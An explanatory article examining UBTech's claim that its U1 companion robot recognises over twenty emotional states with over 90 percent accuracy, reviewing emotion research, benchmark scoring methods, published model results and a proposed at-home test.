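The short list of basic emotions comes mainly from the work of the American psychologist Paul Ekman. In *Constants across cultures in the face and emotion* (1971), Ekman and Friesen tested 189 adults and 130 children of the Fore, a people of New Guinea who had had little contact with outsiders. They told each person a short story, for example about a man whose child has died, and asked which of two or three photographed faces matched it. Most of the Fore picked the face that Americans would pick, although the adults did not reliably tell fear from surprise.

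In *Basic Emotions* (1999), Ekman went beyond six emotions and named fifteen, including embarrassment, guilt, relief and contentment. He treated each as a family of related states. A list of twenty-odd labels is not much longer. For *What Scientists Who Study Emotion Agree About* (2016), he surveyed other specialists and received 149 answers. Between 76 and 91 percent accepted anger, fear, disgust, sadness and happiness as established by evidence, but only 40 to 50 percent accepted embarrassment, and 6 percent accepted gratitude.

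Cowen and Keltner (2017) found a larger number, 27, in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*. They showed 2,185 short videos, of anything from weddings to snakes, to 853 people. Some participants described their feelings in their own words, some chose from a list of 34 emotions, and some rated each clip on 14 scales, such as how pleasant it was. The 27 categories were independent patterns that recurred across the sets of answers, and they included awkwardness, nostalgia, relief and craving. Some categories blended into each other, as anxiety did into fear and fear into horror.

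If 27 is right, UBTech's "more than 20" is an ordinary number. But the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett doubts that there is a fixed number of emotions. Barrett argues that the brain constructs each emotion on the spot from bodily sensations, past experience and the concepts a person has learned. Two episodes of anger may therefore have little in common apart from the word, and people who have learned different words will divide up their feelings differently. *Nature of Emotion Categories* (2018), by Barrett, Khan and colleagues, disputed the 2017 findings, and Cowen and Keltner replied in the same journal.

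The 27 categories could be a product of the 34 words that participants chose from, but Cowen and Keltner have decent evidence against this, because participants who used their own words produced similar patterns. Averaging is a harder problem. Patterns that hold across hundreds of people do not show how finely any one person distinguishes feelings, and people vary a lot in this trait, which Barrett calls emotional granularity. Some people use "sad", "anxious" and "angry" almost interchangeably for feeling bad. If a U1 told such an owner that they felt disappointment rather than sadness, it is unclear what would make the robot right.

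Du Changde, Lu Yizhuo and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tried to study emotion in AI models without giving them a list of emotions to choose from. 赵 (2026), in *硅基生命？研究显示大模型能自发形成“情绪地图”*, reports on their paper, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 4 December. They worried that a model asked to label a video's emotion might only be repeating labels from its training. So they presented 2,180 videos three at a time and asked which one evoked a feeling most unlike the other two. Models that handle only text were given written descriptions of the videos. From more than 12 million such choices, the researchers extracted 30 dimensions for each type of model.

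These dimensions correlated with human ratings on 34 emotion categories and 14 scales, the same numbers Cowen and Keltner used. The videos formed clusters with gradual transitions between them. The multimodal models' dimensions predicted activity at least as well as human emotion ratings did in some of the brain regions people use to understand others.

This is good evidence that a model can learn fine distinctions between feelings without labels for the task. It does not settle the dispute with Barrett, because the models learned from material that people produced, which is full of emotion words. The task also differed from the U1's. The models judged what a video would make a viewer feel, whereas the U1 has to judge what its owner does feel, without being shown what caused the feeling.

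### Do feelings show?

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), the most thorough critique of reading emotions from faces, reviewed more than 1,000 papers. For each of six emotions, it examined whether people usually make the expected face when they have the feeling, and whether they usually have the feeling when they make the face.

On average, people scowled in fewer than 30 percent of the cases in which they were angry, although a scowl is the expected expression of anger. They also scowl when they concentrate or when the sun is in their eyes. Both facts matter for a robot that watches its owner all day. Suppose, for illustration, that the owner is angry in 50 out of 1,000 moments and scowls in 30 percent of those, or 15 times. If the owner also scowls in 5 percent of the other 950 moments, that adds about 48 scowls without anger. Fewer than one in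 four of the scowls the robot sees would then come from anger.

The review covers only six emotions, so it does not test embarrassment or relief, and it is mainly about the face. *Mapping the Passions* (Cowen, Sauter and colleagues, 2019), published in the same journal issue, emphasizes these limits. It agrees that six stock faces are a poor guide to emotion and recommends studying more emotions and more signals, including voice, posture and head movement.

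Cowen, Keltner and various co-authors had by then begun to do this, with the same statistical approach as in the study of videos.

| What people judged | Material | Judges | Kinds of emotion they told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own feelings | 2,185 videos | 853 | 27 |
| Faces and bodies | 1,500 photographs | 1,794 | 28 |
| Laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds | 2,032 recordings | 1,105 | 24 |
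| Tone of voice in speech | 2,519 recordings of 100 actors | American and Indian listeners | At least 12 |

The last row is the most relevant to a robot that people talk to. Tone of voice carried at least 12 kinds of emotion, but the speakers were actors trying to convey them. A tired person talking about dinner is likely to convey fewer. Wordless sounds, such as gasps, did much better, but a U1 will hear speech far more often.

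These numbers also measure what observers perceive in a face or voice, not whether the person felt it. The two camps still disagree about how closely expressions match feelings. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), by Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, used a neural network to search 6 million online videos from 144 countries. Across 12 regions of the world, 16 expressions tended to occur in similar situations, such as weddings or sporting events. Barrett replied in the same journal that the network had learned its labels from English-speaking raters, so the study had tested whether faces match those raters' ideas of emotion, not whether they match feelings.

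Brooks and colleagues answered part of this objection in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024). They asked 5,833 people in six countries, including China, to imitate faces from photographs and to say in their own language what each expression meant. They found 28 kinds of expression, 21 of which had much the same meaning in all six countries. So English labels were not the whole explanation, and a U1 might not need a completely different face reader for each market. But people can imitate an expression without feeling the emotion, so the study doesn't show how reliably a face reveals what someone feels.

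Cowen also founded the voice assistant company Hume AI, so at least one of the people who found the larger numbers of emotions has a commercial use for them. That is a reason to read the studies carefully, but it doesn't justify dismissing them. Their samples are much larger than was usual in this field.

### How often do people agree?

Observers can distinguish 28 kinds of expression even though faces are very poor evidence of emotion. This is partly because a group's combined judgments about a category can be very stable even when its members constantly disagree.

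Suppose half of all judges call a certain photograph "embarrassed", and the other half spread their votes evenly over ten other labels, 5 percent each. With a few hundred judges, "embarrassed" wins every time. Yet the chance that two judges picked at random choose the same label is

0.5² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.275

or less than 28 percent. A study that looks for patterns in the crowd would count embarrassment as a recognisable expression, and it would be right to do so. Somebody who asked one judge to name the emotion would often get a different answer from the next judge.

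Measured agreement is usually higher than this, but still modest. In the 2017 video study, participants could choose more than one emotion. Three quarters of the clips produced significant agreement on at least one emotion, and agreement on those clips averaged 54 percent, compared with 27 percent expected by chance.

AffectNet, the collection of face photographs that Wang's electronic pet learned from, has far fewer labels, with eight expressions and a few options such as "uncertain". Its developers, Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, had two people label the same 36,000 images independently, and the two agreed on 60.7 percent of them.

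Emotions are no easier to tell apart in written words. For *GoEmotions* (2020), Demszky and colleagues had at least three raters label each of about 58,000 Reddit comments, using 27 emotions and "neutral". Two or more raters shared a label on 94 percent of the comments, but three or more shared one on only 31 percent. A company could truthfully quote either number, which is one reason UBTech's 90 percent means little without its scoring rule.

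第一财经 mentions the same difficulty in industry, where emotional data is hard to label well in large quantities. More labellers can make the majority answer more dependable, but it may still be wrong because they are all guessing what the person in the photograph felt. That person might know better but is not usually asked.

### Happiness, embarrassment, grievance and fatigue

Launch coverage named four of the states the U1 is supposed to recognise: happiness, embarrassment, grievance and fatigue. They pose quite different problems.

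Happiness is on every list of basic emotions, so it is a broad category. Cowen and Keltner's 27 categories divide it into joy, amusement, satisfaction, relief and others. The face is more helpful for recognizing happiness than any other emotion, since people tend to smile when they find something funny, but they also smile for other reasons. *Social and emotional messages of smiling* (Kraut and Johnston, 1979) found that bowlers smiled much more when they turned to their friends than when they looked at the pins, even after a good roll. An owner may therefore look blank while content on the sofa and smile out of politeness to a visitor.

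The voice helps identify happiness, because laughter is easy to hear, and words help identify the reason for it. A person may say "I got the job" and "the meeting is cancelled" with the same grin, but the first calls for congratulations and the second perhaps for suggesting a film to fill the free time.

Embarrassment has a more distinctive display, if the observer sees all of it. In *Signs of Appeasement*, Keltner (1995) analysed film of people who had just felt embarrassed. Over about five seconds, they typically looked down, tried to suppress a smile, smiled anyway, and turned their heads away, sometimes touching their faces. A photograph taken midway would show a smile, which a system that judges single pictures might well label as happiness. UBTech has not said whether the U1's model analyses sequences.

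An awkward laugh or a stumble over words would be some evidence of embarrassment, but the emotion depends above all on what has happened and who saw it. People can apparently feel embarrassed in front of a robot. Bartneck and colleagues (2010) put people through a mock medical examination and found that they were more embarrassed in front of a robot than in front of a plain technical box. A lifelike robot may therefore cause some of the embarrassment it detects.

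"Grievance" is probably a translation of 委屈 (*wěiqu*), and not a very good one. An English grievance is a complaint, and a person with a grievance tends to be angry. 委屈 is closer to hurt. People feel it when they have been blamed unfairly or misunderstood, often by someone they care about, and have had to accept it without protest. A child scolded for a sibling's mess feels 委屈, and so does an employee blamed for a colleague's mistake.

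Neither Cowen and Keltner's 27 feelings nor their 28 facial expressions include it. It may still be real, since Chinese speakers use the word all the time. This suggests that a Chinese company needs Chinese data and Chinese labellers, and that the label may not transfer well to foreign buyers, whom UBTech charges much more.

Of the four, 委屈 is the hardest for an observer to recognise from the face. The eyes may fill and the lips may press together, but sadness can look the same, and holding back is part of the feeling. The voice might be small or unsteady. 委屈 differs from sadness in its cause, which only words or the situation can reveal. If the owner says "I told them it wasn't my file", the robot has a clue to the cause.

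Distinguishing sadness from feeling wronged is useful because a sad person may want comfort or distraction, while a person who feels wronged usually wants somebody to acknowledge the unfairness. But the robot hears only the owner's side. It can recognise that the owner feels wronged without knowing whether anyone did anything wrong, so a careful reply would acknowledge the feeling without assuming that someone did.

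Fatigue may not be an emotion. Clore, Ortony and Foss (1987), in *The psychological foundations of the affective lexicon*, put words such as "sleepy" in a separate group for bodily conditions. They proposed that a word names an emotion if people count both "feeling" and "being" it as an emotion. "Angry" passes this test, but "ignored" fails because being ignored is something that happens to a person, even though feeling ignored may count as an emotion. The same reasoning would apply to "wronged".

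Other psychologists are less strict. Russell's *A circumplex model of affect* (1980) arranges feelings by how pleasant and how energetic they are, and "tired" fits at the low-energy end. The Profile of Mood States, a questionnaire long used by doctors and sports scientists, has fatigue as one of its six scales. UBTECH's term, "emotional states", is loose enough to include tiredness. But if the twenty-odd states include bodily conditions, the list contains fewer than twenty emotions, and no one outside the company knows whether it also includes hunger or pain.

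Fatigue shows in the face. For *Cues of Fatigue*, Sundelin and colleagues (2013) photographed ten people after normal sleep and again after 31 hours awake. Forty observers rated the sleepless faces as having heavier eyelids, redder eyes, paler skin and more drooping corners of the mouth. They also thought these people looked sadder, so a robot that relies only on the face could easily mistake fatigue for sadness.

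Video works better. Some systems that warn drowsy drivers measure the share of time that the eyelids cover at least 80 percent of the pupil. This takes about a minute of video and a reasonably steady view of the eyes, which is easier to get in a car than in a living room.

### Knowing the situation and the person

UBTech's own example of fatigue barely requires the robot to read a face. According to 罗镇昊, Michael Tam described an owner who comes home after working late. The robot sees that the owner is exhausted, asks whether it was overtime again, and offers to adjust the air conditioning or play soothing music. A clock and a sensor on the front door would be enough to prompt the question. To ask about overtime "again", the robot also has to know when the owner usually comes home and what has kept them out before, which it can't learn from the owner's expression.

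Several experiments suggest that people rely on the situation in much the same way. In *Angry, Disgusted, or Afraid?* (2008), Aviezer, Hassin and colleagues pasted faces onto different bodies. When they put a clear, textbook disgusted face on a person holding something filthy, about nine in ten viewers called it disgust. When they put the same face on a person with a raised fist, only about one in ten did, and most called it anger.

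Intense feelings are hard to read even from real faces. In *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions* (2012), Aviezer, Trope and Todorov showed people photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. Viewers could not tell winners from losers by the face alone, but they could by the body with the face removed. A list of twenty labels would not have helped them, because the faces did not let them separate even feelings as different as triumph and defeat.

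Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) compared how people judge faces and scenarios in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states in photographs*. They used 604 photographs of actors acting out short scenarios, such as a biker watching a sports car reverse into his motorcycle. Some volunteers judged only the scenario, some only the photograph, and some both. Those who had both generally made judgements similar to those of the people who had only read the scenario.

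The scenarios make this result look stronger than it would be at home. They were written to be vivid, and most make the feeling fairly obvious. They also explain what has just happened to the person, whereas the U1 would have to infer this from a remark at the door, the time of day and whatever it remembers, and it could be wrong.

Language models may rely on the story as well. When Zhou and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 and Claude reasoned about the emotions of characters in a conversation, adding pictures made no significant difference. If the U1's model is similar, a better account of the owner's day would improve its understanding more than a better camera would.

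Knowing the person also helps in another way. For *Empathic accuracy in the interactions of male friends versus male strangers* (1992), Stinson and Ickes filmed pairs of men waiting in a room together. Each man then watched the film, stopped it wherever he remembered having a thought or feeling, and wrote it down. His partner watched the same moments and guessed what he had thought or felt. Friends guessed better than strangers, and the researchers concluded that this was largely because they knew about each other's lives outside the room. A friend had some chance of guessing correctly when a man had been thinking about his girlfriend or an exam.

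This is encouraging for UBTech, since a robot that lives with one person for years could in principle build up such knowledge. It could also learn what is normal for that person. Instead of deciding whether a flat voice means sadness in people generally, the software could compare tonight's voice with the same owner's voice on a hundred other evenings. A flat "I'm fine" means little from somebody who always speaks in a monotone, but from somebody who normally chatters from the moment the door opens, it may be the clearest sign the robot will get that something is wrong, even if the robot has no idea which of twenty labels applies.

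Knowing an owner's habits can also mislead the robot. An owner who usually comes home late and miserable may come home late and delighted one night because a project is finished. A robot that relies too heavily on the pattern will dim the lights and play soothing music. The owner's expression is useful here because it contradicts the pattern, and the robot would only need to tell pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones to avoid the mistake.

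A companion robot can also ask questions, which a recogniser in a test cannot. "Overtime again?" is a sensible thing to say to an owner who is tired, sad or feeling wronged, and the answer will probably narrow down the emotion more than further analysis of the owner's face.

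## What does "over 90 percent accuracy" mean, and do tested systems reach it?

UBTech's figure of over 90 percent refers to the model's guesses about emotions, though a robot that can ask questions doesn't have to guess every emotion correctly. Depending on the test, a model with that score could be excellent at recognising emotions or rather poor. Published systems score above 90 percent on some tests with six or seven emotions, but the best recent scores on finer distinctions are mostly between 40 and 70 percent.

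### Accuracy and average recall

Accuracy measures how often the system's answer matches the testers' answer, known as the reference label:

accuracy = correct answers / all cases

Accuracy counts every case equally, so a system can score well by doing well on the most common cases. At home, the most common state is probably no particular emotion, which is labeled "neutral" in most emotion tests.

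Recall is a separate figure for each emotion. For embarrassment, it is the share of embarrassed moments that the system labels as embarrassed. Testers can average these figures so that a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. With K emotions, the formula is:

average recall = (recall 1 + recall 2 + … + recall K) / K

Suppose a U1 classifies its owner's emotional state at 1,000 moments. The owner is neutral in 850 of them, and the other 150 are split evenly among 20 other states.

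| State | Moments | Correct answers | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 850 | 833 | 98% |
| The 20 other states together | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 908 | |

accuracy = 908 / 1,000 = 90.8 percent

average recall = (0.98 + 20 × 0.50) / 21 = about 52 percent

UBTech could truthfully advertise this system as over 90 percent accurate, although it gets half of the emotional moments wrong. A program that always answered "neutral" would be 85 percent accurate, so the cameras, microphones and software add less than six points. That program's average recall would be under 5 percent, which is a much better measure of how useful it is.

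Average recall still doesn't show how well the system recognizes each state. It would be 50 percent if the system found half the cases of every state, and also if it found all the cases of ten states and none of the other ten. A buyer who mainly wants the robot to notice fatigue needs the recall for fatigue.

A test can contain emotions in different proportions from daily life. *MATER* (2025) describes a 2025 challenge on emotion in podcasts that used 3,200 test clips, split equally among eight emotions. In such a test, accuracy equals average recall, and a program that always answers "neutral" scores 12.5 percent. If UBTech tested its model on equal numbers of examples of twenty-odd emotional states, 90 percent would be a far stronger result than the same figure from ordinary evenings.

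Even if a robot is 90 percent accurate, it will get about 18 of 180 judgements wrong each day if it makes one a minute for three hours. With the proportions in the example, 27 of the 180 would be emotional moments, and the robot would misjudge 13 or 14 of them. It would also wrongly detect emotion in about three neutral moments.

Most missed emotions would do no harm, since nobody needs a response to every moment of annoyance. Owners might be more bothered by false alarms, such as the robot asking "What's wrong?" three times an evening when nothing is. The mistakes are also unlikely to affect all owners equally, since someone whose face looks sad at rest could get the same wrong judgement every day.

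### How the test changes the score

Acted emotions are usually easier to recognise than those of people at home. RAVDESS, a widely used collection, consists of short recordings by 24 actors who each perform a set of assigned emotions. Each recording is labelled with the assigned emotion, so nobody has to judge what the actor felt. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) pairs RAVDESS with speeches from live parliamentary debates, where, as in a living room, the speaker may not face the camera and other sounds can interfere.

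It also matters whether the model was trained on recordings of the same people it is tested on. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) lists several studies of emotion in speech that split their recordings at random, for example 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. This put the same actors in both parts, so a model could get some answers right because it had learned the actors' voices.

*Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) measured this effect for a related task, detecting depression from speech. Accuracy fell substantially when the test speakers were new to the model. Accuracy was only 62 to 67 percent with sound features that revealed almost nothing about who was speaking.

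The effect is probably smaller for emotions. A speaker in a depression study is either depressed in every recording or in none, so a model can get the label right just by recognising the voice. In a collection like RAVDESS, every actor performs every emotion, so recognising the actor doesn't reveal the emotion. But a model trained on a particular actor's angry recordings should still recognise that actor's anger more easily.

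The U1 is supposed to get to know its owner, so it would be fair to test it after they have spent three months together. The result would not apply to their first evening, and UBTech doesn't say which situation its accuracy figure describes.

The scoring rule can make an even larger difference. Many recent tests let a model name several emotions at once. *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2026) describes a rule called hit rate, which counts an answer as correct if the reference emotion is anywhere among those named. A model that answers "sad, worried, angry" has three chances to be right, with no penalty for the two wrong guesses.

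A stricter rule also takes account of precision, the share of the named emotions that are correct. The usual way to combine precision with recall is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference label is "sad" and the model answers "sad, worried", its hit rate and recall are both 100 percent, but its precision is 50 percent and its F1 score is 67 percent.

*MER-R1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored the same model by both hit rate and F1. On MER2024, a set of video clips labelled with basic emotions, the model reached 93.0 percent by hit rate and 68.5 by F1. Across four such sets, it averaged 82.9 and 59.6. A company could therefore report a figure above 90 for this model by using its hit rate on MER2024.

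Han and colleagues' scoring also merges similar emotions. Before comparing a model's answer with the label, the software replaces each fine emotion with a broad one, using an emotion wheel, a chart with a few broad emotions in the middle and finer ones around them. "Joyful", "content" and "cheerful" all become "happy". This is sensible when a model can choose its own words, because it would otherwise lose marks for synonyms. But a model can then get a high score for "fine-grained" recognition without telling contentment from joy.

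If each label is scored as a separate yes-or-no question, a system can pick the wrong emotion every time and still score over 90 percent. With 21 labels, each wrong pick produces two wrong answers, a yes for the emotion picked and a no for the correct one. The other 19 answers are right, and 19 out of 21 is 90.5 percent. There is no evidence that UBTech counted this way, but its press release doesn't rule it out.

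Testers also tend to leave out the difficult clips, because when no majority of labellers agrees on a clip, there is no answer to score against. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that this excludes about 31 percent of IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, and 36 percent of CREMA-D, another acted collection. *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026) notes that all the labellers agreed on only about 20 percent of IEMOCAP's utterances.

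Researchers commonly exclude recordings on which labellers disagree. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) strongly recommends removing every recording with an agreement score below 0.71. The podcast challenge used spontaneous speech and at least five labellers per clip, but its test set also excluded clips without agreement, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (2025).

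Suppose a system is right about 90 percent of the clips that remain after a loss of 31 percent, and would be right about half of the others. Its accuracy on everything would be

0.69 × 0.90 + 0.31 × 0.50 = 0.776

or about 78 percent.

For *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), four people relabelled samples from existing dialogue datasets. They agreed more often on neutral and common emotions than on rare ones, so discarding clips that labellers disagree on removes a larger share of the rare emotions. Rare emotions are the ones that would make UBTech's list longer than other companies'.

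One argument for the practice is that an answer is hard to mark when nobody knows the correct one. A companion robot could also hold back when it is unsure, as a tactful person would. But then the company should report both how often the robot holds back and how often it is right when it answers.

The reference label can come from the person who had the feeling or from an observer. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) compared a vision-language model's descriptions with both kinds of label, in experiments where people worked with a robot. The average similarity in meaning was 0.860 with observers' labels and 0.693 with the participants' own. These scores are not percentages of correct answers, and they come from separate studies. The participants also reported their emotions only after the robot had finished handing over the objects, so they may have misremembered what they felt.

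*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that human and AI annotators matched people's own labels poorly on 28 emotions. Agreement was still poor when the researchers merged the 28 into seven broad groups, so confusion between similar emotions, such as annoyance and anger, does not fully explain the mismatch.

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for UBTech. It tested models trained on onlookers' labels against speakers' own ratings, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The models scored about 0 on how energetic the speakers felt and about 0.3 on how pleasant the feeling was, but the pleasantness score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the subject mattered personally to the speaker. Owners will presumably talk to a companion about things that matter to them. However, telling pleasant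 feelings from unpleasant ones is much easier than choosing among twenty states.

### How systems score now

*MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent test, gave 20 models 6,500 short video clips from existing collections, divided into eight tasks. The models only had to choose from the possible answers listed in the prompt. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an overall recognition score of 39.3 percent. On the fine-grained task, where a clip can have more than one emotion, it found 38.6 percent of the reference emotions. *OmniOPSD* (2026) reports a higher overall score, 42.4 percent, for a model trained specifically to recognise emotions.

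These scores are far below 90 percent, but the test may be unfair. Zhang and colleagues didn't train the models for the tasks beforehand, which UBTech could have done with its own model. Gemini also received only images and text, and in one failure they describe, it missed fear that was obvious from the sound.

The scoring is not very stable either. An AI model does it, and Han and colleagues had to use a different model because the original was no longer available. AffectGPT, an emotion-recognition model, scored 11.9 percent in the original study and 19.7 percent in theirs. A three-point gap between two systems on this test is therefore weak evidence that one is better, although a fifty-point gap is still meaningful.

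A longer list of emotions doesn't always make a task harder. The best model scored 68 percent with six categories in noisy clips, 33 percent with nine in laboratory recordings, and 53 percent with fifteen in clips from less controlled settings. The type of clip matters as much as the number of labels, so "more than 20" emotions doesn't by itself show how difficult UBTech's test was.

Scores are higher in Hu, Yu and colleagues' *EmoBench-M* (2025). It has 13 tasks, and those with fixed answers offer two to eight choices. Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 70.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 66.5, compared with 25.4 for random guessing. Gemini did especially well on humour and sarcasm, which are included in that average, but averaged 62.3 on the conversation tasks, which are closer to a companion's work. It correctly identified acted emotions in speech, from eight options, 72.1 percent of the time.

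Hu and colleagues had also removed ambiguous clips, keeping only those where the majority answer of three reviewers matched the original label. Even so, Gemini misidentified the emotion in more than a quarter of the remaining clips, which covered eight acted emotions. It tended to confuse fear with sadness, and calm with happiness or neutrality. Mistaking calm for either of those would hardly matter in a companion robot, but confusing fear with sadness would, because a frightened person and a sad one need different replies.

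*EmoNet-Face* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to UBTech's claim in the number of emotions it covers, with 40 categories, including embarrassment, disappointment and fatigue. The researchers generated 2,500 faces with AI and had experts with psychology degrees rate how strongly each face showed each emotion. They then measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

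Agreement between pairs of experts averaged only 0.20. The paper calls this moderate, but by a common rule of thumb it would be slight. A model the researchers trained for the task agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. General-purpose models were erratic and, on average, did not reliably beat random guessing.

This shows that a specialised system can match trained people on a list twice as long as UBTech's. But those people agreed with each other so little that matching them falls far short of 90 percent accuracy. The faces were also AI-generated still images made to show strong expressions. On a related set of images with yes-or-no labels, the experts agreed most about fatigue, which is encouraging because fatigue is one of the states named at the U1's launch.

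Results for fine-grained emotions in video lie between those of *MME-Emotion* and *EmoBench-M*. Han and colleagues report an F1 score of 70.7 on the OV-MERD+ set, after merging similar emotions as described above. *OmniOPSD* scored 59.5 on the same set. *MER 2026* (Lian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.3 as the best of its own baseline results for this year's round of a large annual competition, on a new set of 1,000 clips. Entrants may have scored higher.

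| Test | Categories | Data | Measure | Best result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME-Emotion, all tasks | 3 to 15 in single-answer tasks | 6,500 video clips | Recognition score | 42.4% (OmniOPSD) | Not reported |
| MME-Emotion, fine-grained task | Not stated, several per clip | Video clips | Share of reference emotions found | 38.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Not reported |
| EmoBench-M, all tasks | 2 to 8 in tasks with fixed answers | Up to 500 clips per task | Mostly accuracy | 70.5 (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | No score in the main results |
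| EmoBench-M, acted speech | 8 | 500 clips | Accuracy | 72.1% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | No score in the main results |
| EmoNet-Face | 40 | 2,500 AI-generated faces | Agreement with experts (weighted kappa) | About the same as an expert | 0.20 between experts |
| OV-MERD+ | Open, then merged into broad groups | Video clips | F1 | 70.7 (MER-R1) | Not reported |

Few of these tests have a proper human score, so it is hard to say how good 70 percent is. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) cites one for IEMOCAP, where people identified four main emotions with 69 percent accuracy. If ordinary listeners do no better than that with four emotions, a machine that identifies over twenty with more than 90 percent accuracy either is far better than people or was given an easier test.

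The Wuhan team reports a lower figure for its longer list of expressions. *Researchers break robot 'emotional barrier'* (Liu and Chen, 2026), published in China Daily, describes a system from Huazhong University of Science and Technology that tracks small movements of the eyes, nose and mouth. It recognises seven basic emotions, counting neutral, with an average accuracy of 95 percent "in real-world scenarios". For 15 compound expressions, such as "happily surprised", the team reports a precision of 70 percent, which it describes as rare in the field.

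Precision and accuracy are different measures, so the drop is not exactly 25 points. The article doesn't describe the test either, so I have some of the same doubts about the 95 percent as about UBTech's 90. Still, the same team reported 95 percent for seven emotions and a much lower figure for fifteen, while UBTech claims over 90 percent for more than twenty.

In 2020, *GoEmotions* reported an average F1 score of 0.46 for a model that sorted written comments into 27 emotions and neutral. On *EmoBench-M*, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 62.3 and its later Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 70.5. Newer models exist and may well score higher.

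On *EmoBench-M*'s basic recognition tasks, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL scored only slightly higher with 72 billion parameters (54.8) than with 7 billion (51.7). Han and colleagues' starting model recognised emotions slightly better when it answered immediately than when it reasoned first, but their training method reversed this. Across the 20 models Zhang and colleagues tested, those that reasoned in more steps generally scored higher. On balance, a small model on the robot might recognise emotions nearly as well as a large one in the cloud, which would let UBTech keep the pictures and sound in the user's home without losing much accuracy.

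Emotions are harder to recognize when the owner is silent. Lian and colleagues tested systems on six emotion categories, using clips of two people in conversation. The best combination of face, voice and words identified the speaker's emotion correctly in about 82 percent of cases. For the listener, the highest accuracy was 61 percent, from a system that used only the picture. Adding the sound and the words lowered accuracy, presumably because they came from the other person.

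This gap arises partly because the organisers trained the systems only on people who were speaking and measured the two figures on different sets of clips. But the U1 is supposed to notice, without a wake word, when its owner needs attention, and an owner on the sofa with the television on will often be listening rather than speaking.

### When UBTech's figure would be plausible

The figure is plausible if the test was easy in several of these ways at once. For example, Han and colleagues reported 93 percent on MER2024, where the labels were basic emotions chosen by majority vote and several answers were allowed. A test with twenty-odd labels could produce a similar number if actors performed each state clearly, the testers removed doubtful clips and neighbouring states counted as the same.

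Accuracy over 90 percent is also plausible if the testers' words gave the emotion away. When a tester says "They blamed me for something I didn't do", a good language model can name the feeling without a camera. One or two dozen such sentences for each emotional state would be a reasonable first check for a company developing a companion, but they wouldn't reveal much about how well the model recognizes the feelings of an owner who says "I'm fine" when upset.

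And a high figure is easy to reach if most of the test consisted of neutral moments, as the invented example shows.

UBTech's figure would exceed the published results if the model had to identify which of more than twenty states a person was in, for people who were not in its training data, in unscripted conversation, and match what those people said they felt. The closest result above is Han and colleagues' F1 score of 70.7, on a task that is easier in most of these respects. An average recall of over 90 percent under these conditions would be a major advance, and a company that had achieved it would have good reason to publish the details.

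UBTech's figure is still possible. The company may have better data than university researchers, particularly for Chinese speakers, and none of the tests above let a system learn about one person over months. But UBTech announced the figure before any customer had lived with the robot.

### A test at home

A fair test would use retail robots running the software customers get, in the homes of people whose recordings UBTech has never used. Sixty households would be enough if they covered a range of ages and, for a product sold abroad, more than one language. UBTech would have to publish its list of states before the test and leave the software unchanged until the end.

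For four weeks, each participant's phone would buzz five times a day, at random moments when the participant was in the room with the robot. The participant would choose one state from UBTech's list, or "neutral", to describe the half minute before the buzz. The robot would already have recorded its single best guess for that half minute. The participant must not see the guess, because people may well adopt a label that a machine suggests, and the robot must not have access to the participant's answer.

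This would yield up to 8,400 pairs of answers. If 15 percent of the moments were emotional, each of 20 states would come up about 63 times. The margin of error would be roughly 12 percentage points either way for a single state, but only about 3 for the average over all the states. Both margins would be somewhat larger in practice, since answers from the same person tend to be similar.

People are not perfect judges of their own feelings, so the test should also measure how consistently they report them. After one buzz in ten, the phone could repeat its question about the same half minute a few minutes later. If participants gave the same answer only 80 percent of the time, nobody could reasonably expect the robot to match them 90 percent of the time.

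Participants who agreed could also share some of the half-minute recordings with a friend and two strangers, who would make their own guesses. Their guesses would provide the human score that most published tests lack. The robot should also have to beat two simple programs, one that always answers "neutral" and one that guesses only from what the participant usually reports at that time of day.

The testers should fix the scoring rule in advance and publish:

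- accuracy over all the moments, including those on which the friend and the strangers disagreed
- recall and precision for each state, and the average recall
- the number of times the robot gave no answer
- separate results for the first and last weeks, to show whether the robot had learned anything about its owner

UBTech's claim would be true in its strongest sense if accuracy and average recall both exceeded 90 percent when measured against the participants' own answers. If only accuracy did, the claim would be true in the same way as it is for the system in the invented example.

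A single owner could try a rougher version by writing down their mood at each buzz and then asking the robot, "How do I seem to you?" The robot might reply tactfully instead of giving its actual estimate, and the question itself could change the owner's mood. Over four weeks the robot would give 140 answers, and at 90 percent accuracy it should get about 126 right. But if the owner was neutral 85 percent of the time, a robot that always said "You seem fine" would get 119 right, so the most informative answers would be the 21 from times when the owner wasn't neutral.

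## How could the robot remember someone for years, and who controls the record?

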